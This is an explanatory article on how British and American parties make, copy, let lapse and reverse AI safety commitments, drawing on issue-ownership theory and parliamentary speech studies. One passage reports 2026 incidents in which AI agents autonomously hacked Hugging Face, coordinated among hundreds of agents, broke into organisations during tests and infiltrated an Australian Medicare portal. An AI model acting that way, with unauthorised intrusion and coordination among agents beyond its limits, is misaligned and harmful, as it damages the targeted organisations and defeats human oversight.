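# How political parties take up, copy and drop commitments on AI safety

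## What an AI safety commitment is and how it can be undone

In its manifesto for the July 2024 general election, Britain's Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted by the law firm Bird & Bird in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. Labour won. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* that the country had no legislative framework for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day).

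An AI safety commitment is a public undertaking by a party, a leader or a government to reduce serious harm from artificial intelligence. It can be a promise, an order, a law or a public body. British and American governments have made many such commitments since 2023. Rivals copied some of them, successors cancelled others, and some, including Labour's, have not yet produced a rule that companies must obey. Explaining this requires political science as well as knowledge of the technology, because the politician who makes a safety promise may well have left office before it falls due.

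The definition leaves out much of what politicians do about AI. A single legislator's bill, for example, commits nobody else until a party or government adopts it. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prohibit "artificial superintelligence", defined roughly as AI able to neutralise or displace the human authorities responsible for it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar proposed a similar ban in the United States (Mondaq, 2026). Neither proposal binds its sponsors' parties.

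### Narrow and wide senses of safety

In its narrow sense, "safety" covers loss of human control over an AI system and the deliberate misuse of one for weapons or cyberattack. The wide sense also includes worries about jobs, children, data centres and energy prices. Governments can be unsure which sense they mean. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described British ministers in October 2026 as struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

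A party can lead on one AI safety issue and not on another. Voters who trust a party on wages may also trust it on redundancies caused by AI, but its record on wages has no bearing on whether a laboratory can contain its own systems. When Keir Starmer succeeded Rishi Sunak as prime minister in 2024, a commentator quoted in GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer* expected the emphasis to move from Sunak's concern with existential risk to short-term harms such as bias and damage to workers' rights. On that reading, both parties would have been "for AI safety" but concerned about different harms.

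Some systematic evidence suggests that the choice of problem matters. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), surveyed 129 US state legislators and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. They found early cooperation across party lines, which they attribute partly to no party clearly owning the many problems that AI could be linked to. Cooperation became harder as legislators tied AI to subjects on which the parties already held settled, opposing positions. The survey had a response rate of about 2%. The laws concerned particular uses of AI in particular sectors, so the findings apply more to the wide sense of AI safety than to frontier models.

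Much of the other evidence has the same limit. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cited an exit poll from the US midterm elections of November 2026 in which 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters angry about their electricity bills and voters afraid of uncontrollable machines would both give that answer. The firm also counted more than 40 successful ballot measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that the first kind of voter was not rare.

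The narrow sense came to wide public attention through a series of incidents in the summer and autumn of 2026. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) gives most of the dates. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had, on its own, hacked into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that about 1,200 agents (programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instruction) had found a way to message each other and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR also cautioned that the records were incomplete and that it had used other AI agents to read them, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations during tests, and Meta and Google later acknowledged similar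 cases. On 24 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. The portal held aggregate data, and his government said the agent had reached no personal information. Four days later OpenAI delayed its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns raised by its own researchers. By then some company leaders were asking for a slower pace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September and a second part in November. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called him the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down. Critics, however, told the Associated Press that many of the events came from lax security at the companies, and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, put the chance of an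 existential catastrophe from AI at "close to zero", which Exame noted was a personal estimate.

These incidents fall under the narrow sense, but some of the remedies politicians proposed go beyond it. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, asked why developers should not pay for the damage their systems cause. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes him as saying "if you break it, you pay for it". A liability rule that broad could cover both a hacked company and a family harmed by a chatbot, so support for it would be weak evidence of concern about loss of control in particular.

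### Six forms, from speech to statute

How long a commitment lasts depends partly on its form. In July 2023, the Biden administration published the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, presenting the companies' promises as one step and saying that an executive order and bipartisan legislation would come next. These three forms run roughly from easiest to hardest to undo. Two weaker forms are easier to undo than company promises, and a public institute falls somewhere between promises and legislation.

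A commitment made in **a speech** lapses when the speaker stops repeating it or a successor says something else. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer in July, told a committee of MPs that he wanted countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit of November 2027. International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four aims as human control, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent assessment, and public benefit. Burnham could drop all of this without signing anything. Labour quietly let an earlier spoken promise drop. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary in 2024, had said that Labour would put Britain's AI Safety Institute on "a statutory footing", as the newsletter Transformer reported at the time. By March 2026, according to Hersey's *How AI sovereignty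 has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* (2026), the minister for AI was saying that the institute needed no additional statutory powers.

**A manifesto pledge** is a written promise that a party makes before an election. No court will enforce it, and the party's leaders can drop it without notice by leaving the promised bill out of the government's programme. A change of leader does not automatically end it. Burnham said he was "going to work to the 2024 manifesto", according to Full Fact's *Government Tracker*, an independent record of British government promises. The penalty for dropping a pledge is political, and it depends on someone tracking whether pledges are kept. Full Fact found nearly 300 measurable pledges in Labour's manifesto. It has so far assessed 95 pledges, including some from later announcements, but not the one on powerful AI models.

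**A voluntary accord** has companies as well as a government behind it. Fifteen companies had joined the 2023 commitments before Apple signed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a later one, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Each company agrees to run technical controls, have an internal team check them, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text provides for no common auditor appointed by government and no single method of testing. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Amodei, after signing, called it only "a start", as Basu reported. Any signatory can leave by announcing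 it, or can stay and do less. The government can end its side by no longer asking companies to keep their commitments. If anything protects an accord, it is that companies would be embarrassed to leave in front of their competitors.

**An executive order** is a directive from the US president with the force of law, and the next president can revoke it by signing another. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a rule about trade unions. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked the 2001 order in 2009. Donald Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI in January 2025. Congress can also override an order that rests on powers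 it has delegated, and a court can strike one down. An order can also fail without being revoked. Obama ordered the first step towards closing the prison at Guantánamo Bay in his first week in office, but the prison was still open in 2024.

The form of a commitment is a poor guide to how strict it is. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI security directs agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. In November, House members Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill that would make a review of similar length mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

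**A public institute** is harder to remove in practice than an order because it has staff, a budget and working relations with companies, and because closing it is visible. In law it may be no safer. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is not a regulator and relies on developers to cooperate. Its American counterpart had no basis in statute in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A minister or department head can reorganise or close a body that has no statutory basis, and a legislature can refuse to fund it.

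A commitment can also weaken over time. The American institute began as the AI Safety Institute, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) found in November that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said staff had been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear interference with the institute's findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money.

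**A statute** can be repealed or amended only by another act of the legislature. A US president cannot do this alone, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump "Undo"?*, which takes the point from earlier work by the Congressional Research Service. Courts can still strike a statute down, and in a federal country the national legislature can override, or preempt, a state's law without the state's consent. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, described a draft federal law that would preempt state rules on how developers build AI models. The preemption would last three years unless Congress renewed it. The office of one of the draft's sponsors said it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Whether companies' duties would shrink depends on what the federal law put in place of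 the state rules.

Putting a commitment in statute makes it harder to undo, but also harder to correct if the statute sets the wrong test for danger, and people disagree about how much permanence is wise. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or action when public and company assessments differ. It wants an AI Safety and Security Bill and a separate regulator able to pause risky training and prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers have been more cautious. When members of the House of Lords proposed last-resort powers to shut down AI systems, the Cabinet Office answered that blocking access in Britain would not stop others from developing or misusing such systems elsewhere. The AI minister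 had said in March that the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong. The committee accepted part of the case for caution, writing that regulation must become more flexible to keep pace with the technology.

### Four outcomes and how to recognise them

Parties and governments in different countries treat commitments in four recurring ways. Two concern who gets the credit for a commitment, and two whether it survives.

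A party **owns** a commitment when voters have a lasting view that it handles the issue better, or cares about it more, than other parties do. The evidence has to be voter surveys that name the parties, ask about AI risk in the narrow sense, and get the same answer over several years and under more than one leader. Sponsoring the most bills is not enough. In Congress, at least, members of both parties were working on the issue in late 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported the launch of a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus chaired by two Democrats and a Republican.

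A rival party **mirrors** a commitment when it adopts the same position in whole or in part. An observer can look for mirroring by comparing dated texts for the same duty on the same companies, but it is harder to tell who copied whom. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK Conservative government's consultation response of February 2024, made the case for future "targeted, binding requirements" on developers of highly capable models, and Labour's manifesto followed in June. Those two texts alone suggest that Labour copied the Conservatives, but LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023) shows that Labour had promised binding rules the previous November, while Sunak was saying that he would not "rush" to regulate. Even the full sequence does not prove that either party copied the other, because both may have been listening to the same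 experts.

A commitment **lapses** when nobody carries it out and nobody formally withdraws it. Identifying a lapse therefore requires a date by which the commitment should have been met. If the promise names no date, the end of the parliamentary term is a reasonable substitute, and any verdict before then is provisional. Existing trackers help only partly. In Full Fact's *Government Tracker FAQs*, a pledge on which work has not begun can be rated "Wait and see", while "Not kept" covers promises that ministers have openly abandoned or altered as well as those they have broken. A researcher counting lapses would have to separate these cases by hand.

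A **reversal** occurs when a commitment has been carried out and someone with the authority to undo it then does so, through a revoking order, a repealing act or a formal closure. It is the easiest to spot because it leaves a document. Without such a document the label does not apply, however little of the original remains. The American institute is hard to classify. It was set up, so it did not lapse, and nobody has abolished it, so it has not been reversed. An observer who checked only whether it existed would count it as intact, and would overlook that it has no director and that its research is unpublished.

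## Theories of why parties claim, copy or abandon an issue

Political scientists sort issues by whether people disagree about the goal. On a position issue, such as abortion, parties and voters want different things. On a valence issue, a term Donald Stokes introduced in 1963, nearly everyone wants the same thing and parties compete over which of them would deliver it. Keeping AI systems under human control looks like a valence issue, since no party campaigns for the opposite. Licensing AI developers looks more like a position issue, because some politicians and voters think it would do more harm than good. A party can therefore promise safety at little risk, and usually meets opposition only when it proposes specific measures.

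### What it means to own an issue

Ian Budge and Dennis Farlie argued in 1983 that each party mostly talks about the subjects on which voters already trust it and avoids the rest. Budge (1992), in *Postwar Issues in 23 Democracies*, contrasted such "saliency" theories with the confrontational view, in which parties take opposite sides of the same questions. Egan (2013), in *Partisan Priorities*, a book on American parties, credits Budge and Farlie with introducing the term "issue ownership". In their account, a party owned an issue when voters identified the party with it because of its good record in government. They measured how much attention each manifesto gave to each subject and assumed that voters' associations matched, without asking voters. Walgrave, Tresch and Lefevere (2015), in *The Conceptualisation and Measurement of Issue Ownership*, object that what a party stresses may be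 a cause or a consequence of ownership but is not the same thing. By that standard, a manifesto line on frontier AI shows that a party wants to be associated with the issue, but voters may not have noticed.

Petrocik (1996), in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case Study*, applied the idea to the United States and to survey data. He defined ownership as a reputation for being better able to handle a problem, which a party builds through a history of attention, initiative and innovation. He argued that most voters want a problem fixed and do not much mind how, so a campaign succeeds less by changing their opinions than by changing which problem they have in mind when they vote. He tested this on presidential elections from 1960 to 1992, using news reports to identify what the candidates stressed and survey answers to identify which problems worried voters. Candidates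 stressed different problems, election results followed voters' concerns, and those concerns affected individual votes beyond what the usual predictors explained.

Researchers usually measure issue ownership by asking people which party would handle an issue better. Warner, in *Governing Party Issue Ownership and How Citizens Assess Conditions*, summarises the American pattern: voters trust Democrats more on the environment, healthcare, education and the safety net, and Republicans more on immigration, crime, defence and low taxes, with AI on neither list.

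Petrocik's definition combines being good at handling an issue with caring about it. Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresch (2012), in *The Associative Dimension of Issue Ownership*, separated the two. Competence ownership is the belief that a party is best placed to deal with an issue. Associative ownership is the link that makes a party come to mind when a voter thinks of the issue, whether or not the voter thinks well of the party. The researchers surveyed Belgians around the 2009 elections and asked which party respondents spontaneously thought of for each issue, adding that it need not be the one whose position they found most compelling. Respondents also scored every party's suitability to deal with the issue from 0 to 10.

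Association and competence differed even where ownership was clearest. In a web panel of 6,624 Flemish voters, 95% associated the environment with the Greens, but only 59% gave them the top score for competence on it. The Liberals reached 35% and the Christian Democrats 28%, since respondents could give several parties the same top score. The panel was not representative, but smaller representative surveys found similar figures for association, 87% in Flanders and 85% in Wallonia. Competence directly affected the vote. Association did so only among voters who thought the issue important, and even then it changed the probability of voting for a party by no more than a few percentage points on average.

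A small party could become the first party voters think of on AI safety while they still trust a larger party to run the regulator. A survey with only the usual question about which party would best handle the issue would not detect this.

### Why owners follow priorities more than opinion

Voters might trust one party more on an issue because they like its policies, because it gets results, or because it visibly puts the issue first. Egan tested these explanations against four decades of American data, including thousands of survey questions about which party handled an issue better. He rejected the first two. Voters did not particularly like the policies of the party they trusted more on an issue. For example, the typical voter was more likely to agree with Republicans on jobs and with Democrats on foreign policy, roughly the reverse of the parties' reputations. Conditions also did not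 detectably improve on an issue when the party trusted on it held power, and most people paid too little attention to the indicators to have noticed.

Egan did find evidence that parties prioritize the issues they own. Party supporters, from leaders to ordinary voters, consistently ranked these issues above others, and in office the parties passed major laws and spent federal money on them. Egan therefore defines issue ownership as a long-term positive association between a party and an issue, which the party creates and reinforces by prioritizing the issue in spending and lawmaking. This standard is demanding for AI safety because it is based on statutes and budgets, of which there have been few, and gives little weight to summits and speeches.

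He also limits the idea to what he calls consensus issues, where Americans of all ideologies share the goal and hold the federal government responsible for reaching it. Egan (2013) adds in the chapter *Consensus Issues* that neither party can risk openly opposing such a goal, though they can still disagree over how high it should rank. AI safety is probably a shared goal, but it counts as a consensus issue only if enough voters think that government, rather than the companies, should do the work.

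Owning an issue can also make a party less responsive to voters on it, because the activists who care most about the issue are unusually rigid. Egan gives the example of taxation. In an April 2012 CNN survey, 72% of Americans favoured a minimum tax rate of 30% for people earning $1 million or more a year. The House Republicans' budget that spring would have cut the top income tax rate from 35% to 25%. All but six of the 242 House Republicans had signed a pledge, run by the lobby group Americans for Tax Reform, to oppose increases in income tax rates. Senator Richard Lugar, one of the few Republicans in Congress who had not signed, lost his primary that May after another group, the Club for Growth, spent an estimated $1.7 million against him.

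If a party came to own AI safety in this way, its commitment would probably outlast the public's interest, because activists would punish any retreat. Supporters of binding rules might welcome that, but opponents could reply that the same activists would defend a badly designed rule long after its faults became clear.

### How parties win and lose an issue

Republicans took most of a decade to gain ownership of taxation as an issue. Until the 1970s their fiscal policy rested on balanced budgets. Howard Jarvis, an activist, had worked with California Republicans on limiting taxes since the late 1960s, and in 1978 the state's voters approved his Proposition 13, which capped property taxes. In Congress, Republicans rallied to a bill to cut income tax rates by about 30%. It had little chance of passing when it was introduced in 1977, but became the centrepiece of Ronald Reagan's tax cuts in 1981.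 From then until 2012 survey respondents consistently rated the party as better on taxes, and Bill Clinton's efforts to cut taxes for families in the mid-1990s barely reduced its lead. Democrats' ownership of healthcare was as secure, and survived a Republican expansion of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, in 2003.

A party seems to need persistence before voters associate it with an issue. In a 2015 review, Walgrave and colleagues describe how the Swiss People's Party became the party voters associate with immigration as it grew from a small agrarian party into a large national-conservative one. Short-term efforts do much less. In an online experiment in Belgium, *Steal me if you can!* (Tresch, Lefevere and Walgrave, 2015) found that parties could not use campaign messages to take over an issue that voters associated with a rival. Parties could strengthen their hold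 on their own issues, but only briefly, and only where their reputation was not already very strong. Campaigning on a rival's issue may even remind voters of the rival's link to it.

Perceptions of competence change more easily. A party can improve its rating by communicating a great deal about an issue, particularly when the government has handled it badly. Some issues may have no lasting owner. *Issue Ownership and Presidential Campaigning, 1952-2000* (Petrocik and colleagues, 2003) puts the economy, national security and the conduct of officials in this group, because who can claim credit or assign blame depends on events and the record in office. AI safety could also lack a lasting owner. If a serious incident embarrasses whichever party is governing, trust would swing back and forth between the parties and neither would build up a reputation on the issue.

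In the United States, the party that voters associate with an issue is usually also the one they consider competent on it. Walgrave and colleagues expect these two kinds of ownership, association and perceived competence, to diverge more in multiparty systems, where a party can talk about an issue for years without holding the ministry that would let it prove its competence. A party that owns an issue may also have to keep talking about it after it becomes unpopular, because its core supporters expect it to. No party has yet owned frontier AI for long enough to face that problem.

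### Whether ownership is only party loyalty

Loyal voters tend to name their own party as the best on almost everything. If all voters did this, a question about issue ownership would measure only how many supporters each party has. In American survey results published by LSE (2022), both Democrats and Republicans thought their own party was better on all six issues they rated: the environment, poverty, healthcare, national security, terrorism and crime.

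The wording of the usual question makes this worse. In a 2009 experiment described by Walgrave and colleagues, Therriault asked which party would "do a better job", which was "better qualified" and which had "better ideas". The answers differed, and the usual "better job" wording was the most open to partisan bias. Wagner and Zeglovits later interviewed 20 people in depth about how they decided which party was best at handling an issue. Many relied on how much the party seemed to care about the issue or on what they knew of its position, although the question was meant to measure competence.

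One good reply comes from voters without a party. In the results from LSE, independents' average ratings resembled those of the whole sample, with Democrats ahead on the environment, poverty and healthcare, and Republicans ahead on national security and terrorism. The exception was crime, where respondents saw essentially no difference between the parties, although Republicans have traditionally had the advantage. Many American independents do lean towards a party, but a simple lean would favour the same party on every issue.

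In Belgian data, Walgrave and colleagues found that voters' ratings of a party's competence closely tracked how much they liked its ideas in general, with a correlation of 0.68 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was only 0.05 for association, meaning whether voters link the party with an issue. Voters can evidently make that link without approving of the party. Evidence on timing also suggests that loyalty is only part of the explanation. *Microfoundations of party competition and issue ownership* (2018), which used repeated surveys of the same Germans and Britons, reported that people's issue priorities and party attachments influenced each other. The link was strongest among supporters of the German Greens.

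The objection is strongest for issues that voters barely follow. Walgrave and colleagues suspect that people lack the information to judge performance on these issues and fall back on the party they prefer. AI safety is probably still such an issue for many voters. A poll in which one party leads on "handling AI" is therefore weak evidence that the party owns the issue, unless researchers separate out the independents and ask which party comes to mind. *The (in)stability of voters' perceptions of competence and associative issue ownership* reviews research finding that individual voters' judgements of ownership are highly variable, so even stable national figures can hide a good deal of movement.

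### What a rival can do

When one party takes up an issue, its competitors have to respond, even if their response is to stay silent. Older spatial theories of elections place parties on a line from left to right and explain votes by how close each party is to the voter. In these theories, a party can respond to a rival only by moving closer to it or further away. Meguid (2005), in *Competition Between Unequals*, argued that parties can also change how much an issue matters and which party owns it. She studied niche parties, newcomers built around a single issue, by analysing votes for green and radical-right parties in 17 West European countries from 1970 to 2000. The established parties' responses explained the newcomers' successes and failures better than electoral institutions, social conditions or the standard spatial theory did.

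The established party can ignore the issue, move towards the newcomer or oppose it. The predicted effects are as follows.

| Established party's response | Salience of the issue | Who owns the issue | Newcomer's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it (dismissive) | Falls | No change | Falls |
| Moves towards the newcomer (accommodative) | Rises | Passes to the established party | Falls |
| Opposes the newcomer (adversarial) | Rises | Newcomer's hold grows stronger | Rises |

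An established party that stays silent on a newcomer's issue signals to voters that the issue is not worth their attention. If it copies the newcomer's position, it concedes that the issue matters but gives voters a larger and more experienced party that offers the same thing. If it opposes that position, it also draws attention to the issue, while confirming that the newcomer is the party for voters who care about it. An established party may do this deliberately, because the newcomer can take votes from a rival. Meguid argued that Socialist attacks on France's National Front over immigration helped the Front at the expense of the centre right.

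Meguid's evidence applies only loosely to AI safety. Labour and the Conservatives are established parties of similar size, as are the Democrats and Republicans, and copying a promise does not automatically give a party ownership of it when the party that made it first is just as credible. The Belgian experiment also suggests that copying is most likely to transfer ownership early, before voters firmly associate the issue with one party. A small party or campaign group that made AI safety its main cause would be closer to the cases Meguid studied.

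*How challenger party issue entrepreneurship and mainstream party strategies drive public issue salience*, a study of radical-right parties and immigration, argues that when established parties copy a challenger's policies, they help make its issue more important to the public. A party that promises AI rules to neutralise a rival may thus unintentionally increase the number of voters who ask what happened to those rules.

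The mathematical model in Dragu and Fan's *The politics of polarization* points towards the opposite outcome. In the model, parties compete by choosing which issues to raise, and a party has no incentive to promote an issue on which it agrees with its opponent, even if voters are divided about it. Two parties that have made the same promise on AI may therefore each prefer to talk about something else. This is one plausible way for a copied promise to lapse without either party withdrawing it. The two arguments may apply at different stages, with attention rising while one party moves towards the other and fading once they agree.

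However, parties often address issues that another party owns, which researchers call "issue trespassing". *The Revelation Incentive for Issue Engagement in Campaigns* argues that they do so because voters are less inclined to support a party if they do not know its policy on an issue they consider important. Even a party with an unpopular position therefore gains by stating it, because voters who agree will then know where it stands. If AI safety became a leading concern, every party would have to say something about it, and those that had benefited from vagueness would lose that advantage.

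Politicians also copy their opponents' issues after an election. In her 2005 book *Issue Politics in Congress*, Tracy Sulkin compared the themes that losing candidates had stressed with what the winners later did in the US Congress. Winners regularly took up their defeated challengers' issues in their speeches and in the bills they introduced and supported, which Sulkin called issue uptake. Uptake makes sense for a politician who expects to run again, because a challenger's best theme points to a weakness that the next challenger can exploit. A candidate who campaigns on AI safety and loses might therefore still affect policy. But uptake doesn't always change the law, since a member of Congress can take up an issue by sponsoring a bill that has no prospect of passing.

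### How a shared goal becomes a party divide

*Issue Evolution*, a 1989 book by Edward Carmines and James Stimson, sets out a theory of how some issues that once cut across the parties come to divide them. Its main case is race in American politics. In 1964 a larger share of Republicans than of Democrats in both houses of Congress voted for the Civil Rights Act, but Senator Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president that year, voted against it. In the following decades race became one of the clearest divisions between the parties.

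Carmines and Stimson argued that leaders moved first. The parties came to hold distinct stances as different people won office and prominent politicians changed their positions. Activists followed, as people who shared a party's new stance joined it and those who disliked it gradually left. Ordinary voters came last. They had to notice the difference, often through party cues (signals of where a party or its leaders stand), and then care enough to change their opinion or their party. Much of the change among voters took years, as younger people entered the electorate. Carmines and Stimson also stressed that most issues never go through all these stages, so a heated vote in a legislature does not show that the public is about to divide.

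Other scholars dispute that leaders move first. Eric Schickler's *Racial Realignment* (2016) traces the change to the 1930s and 1940s, when unions, Black voters and activists pushed northern Democrats towards civil rights long before national leaders took distinct positions. Egan's history of tax policy also describes activists working in California some years before the national party adopted their cause. Early signs of a party's shift on AI would appear in legislative votes and speeches if leaders move first, but in primaries, local parties and the campaign groups that supply them with ideas if activists do.

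Neither account explains why politicians divide over a subject as new as AI. Jacobson and colleagues propose four "partisan triggers" that can turn a common concern into a party dispute. Legislators may define the problem differently, for instance as a threat to civil rights or as a race with foreign competitors. They may agree on the problem but split over the policy tool, since a new regulator revives arguments about the size of government. They may also divide over who speaks for the proposal, as academics may be acceptable to both parties when civil rights groups or technology executives are not. Finally, they may attach the proposal to an area that already divides the parties, such as criminal justice or labour.

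Advocates can use this deliberately by placing a new issue in whichever existing policy area gives it the best chance, which the same researchers call subsystem shopping. Someone worried about loss of control over AI could present it as a matter of national security, where Republicans have the stronger reputation, or as protection for workers and consumers, which would suit Democrats better. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, a study of parliamentary speeches about AI and work, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) describe a similar pattern in earlier research on digital technology. Parties often avoided technological issues when it was unclear which party owned them, and when they did engage, they interpreted the issues through their ideology and existing reputations. So AI safety may become partisan by taking on the politics of the policy area it is attached to, even if no one changes their mind about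 safety.

### What a commitment is worth in votes

Simple arithmetic helps to explain why parties might make a promise on AI safety and then neglect it. Suppose that 10% of voters decide on AI, and that among them one party leads by 20 points on handling it. In an electorate of 1,000, that means 100 voters, of whom 60 choose the leading party and 40 its rival. The lead is worth 20 votes in 1,000, or 2 percentage points of the overall margin. In general,

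effect on the margin = share of voters who decide on the issue × the party's lead among them.

The issue can add at most two points if those 100 voters would otherwise have split evenly. The actual gain will be smaller if many of those who trust the party on AI would have voted for it anyway, as the loyalty objection implies.

If the rival then copies the commitment and the lead falls to 5 points, the gain drops to 10% of 5, or half a point. The rival has recovered a point and a half by making a promise that it might not have to keep for years. The party that moved first now has less to gain from keeping its own promise, but it still has to draft a bill, find parliamentary time and argue with companies.

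A party risks little by making a commitment on a low-salience issue, because few voters will oppose it over the issue, and little by dropping the commitment, because few will leave. If voters who decide on AI make up 2% of the electorate, a party that loses its whole 20-point lead among them loses 0.4 points overall. If they make up 30%, it loses 6 points, enough to decide many elections. If they make up 10% but only a quarter of them hear that the party has abandoned its promise, it loses half a point even if its whole lead disappears among those who hear.

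A rival that still holds the same promise can change this result. For example, if the first party drops its commitment after the rival has copied it, and its 5-point lead on the issue becomes a 15-point deficit, the margin moves by 2 points. That is four times what the party would lose if its lead fell to zero. Copying may therefore protect a commitment as long as one party is ready to attack the other for dropping it. If both drop it, dissatisfied voters have no party to switch to.

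The example leaves out several factors. Half a percentage point matters in a very close race. A small group that cares intensely, such as safety campaigners or companies facing regulation, can offer money and volunteers that help a party more than the group's own votes do. The issue's salience can jump after an incident. Public demand for rules can also ease once a government has acted, which political scientists call a thermostatic response. Parties also act for reasons other than winning votes, since research on pledge fulfilment finds that they carry out many promises that few voters follow.

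### Rival predictions for AI safety

The theories disagree about what should happen next in ways that evidence can test.

- If Egan is right about priorities, the party that legislates and spends on AI safety over many years will come to own it. If AI safety behaves like the economy, trust will instead swing with incidents and with whoever is in office.
- Meguid's theory implies that a rival can take over the issue by adopting the same position. The Belgian experiment implies that voters will go on thinking of the first party, even if they come to trust the rival as well.
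- After two parties make the same promise, the model by Dragu and Fan implies that both will talk about it less. The research on immigration implies that the public will regard the issue as more important.
- On Carmines and Stimson's account, legislators will divide along party lines before voters do. On Schickler's, activists and local parties will divide before national leaders.
- If ownership only restates loyalty, each party's supporters will prefer their own party on AI and independents will favour neither consistently. A real reputation would give one party a lasting lead among independents.
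- The arithmetic of low salience implies that parties will drop commitments quietly when few voters are watching. If organised activists enforce them, as they did on taxes, commitments will survive even then.

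## What politicians say and how they vote

If politicians divide over AI before voters do, as Carmines and Stimson's theory implies, the division should appear first in speeches, manifestos and votes. Researchers have begun to study all three. Most of their evidence concerns AI in workplaces, policing and other everyday uses, so it bears on frontier AI only indirectly. But it shows what parties agree on and where they start to disagree.

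### Speeches in 33 parliaments

Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches to study how politicians talk about AI and work. The speeches come from 33 national parliaments, including those of the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya, and date from January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, to April 2026.

The researchers searched the collection in two steps. They first used lists of terms in many languages to find 19,411 speeches that might concern AI or automation. They cast this net wide on purpose, because they could discard an irrelevant speech later but could not recover one they had missed. Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro then read each speech in its original language and picked out 5,317 that connected AI to work. For each of these, the model recorded whether the speaker presented AI as a threat or an opportunity, and which of four responses the speaker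 favoured:

- **enablement and investment**, such as infrastructure and help for firms that adopt AI
- **regulation and restriction**, such as workplace safeguards, bans, and taxes meant to slow the replacement of workers
- **training**
- **compensation**, such as unemployment benefits, shorter working hours or a basic income.

A speech could count under two responses, or as both threat and opportunity. The researchers did not give the model the speaker's party, so it could not rely directly on party stereotypes. As a check, a human coder labelled 538 speeches and agreed with the model in 97.8% of cases on whether a speech was about AI and work. On a set of 190 deliberately difficult speeches, a second coder agreed in 85.8% of cases. The labels for threats, opportunities and responses were a little less accurate than those for relevance, but errors of this size are unlikely to explain the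 large differences between parties.

Politicians talked about AI more each year, and increasingly in connection with work. The share of speeches that mentioned AI rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026, and the share of those speeches that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. About one speech in 520 was therefore about AI and work in 2023, compared with about one in 175 in early 2026.

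Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2% were enablement and investment, 21.8% regulation and restriction, 20.6% training and 2.3% compensation. Politicians argued about whether to speed up adoption or control it. Earlier research on automation had led political scientists to expect arguments about how to compensate the losers, but speakers rarely proposed compensation, perhaps because few people could yet show that they had lost a job to AI.

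| Party family | How its speakers described AI's effect on work | What they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | A threat in about 90% of speeches, an opportunity in under a third | Mainly regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More often a threat | Regulation and enablement about equally |
| Social democrats | A threat and an opportunity about equally | Enablement more than regulation |
| Christian democrats, liberals, conservatives and radical right | An opportunity in 80–86% of speeches, a threat in about a third | Mainly enablement and investment |

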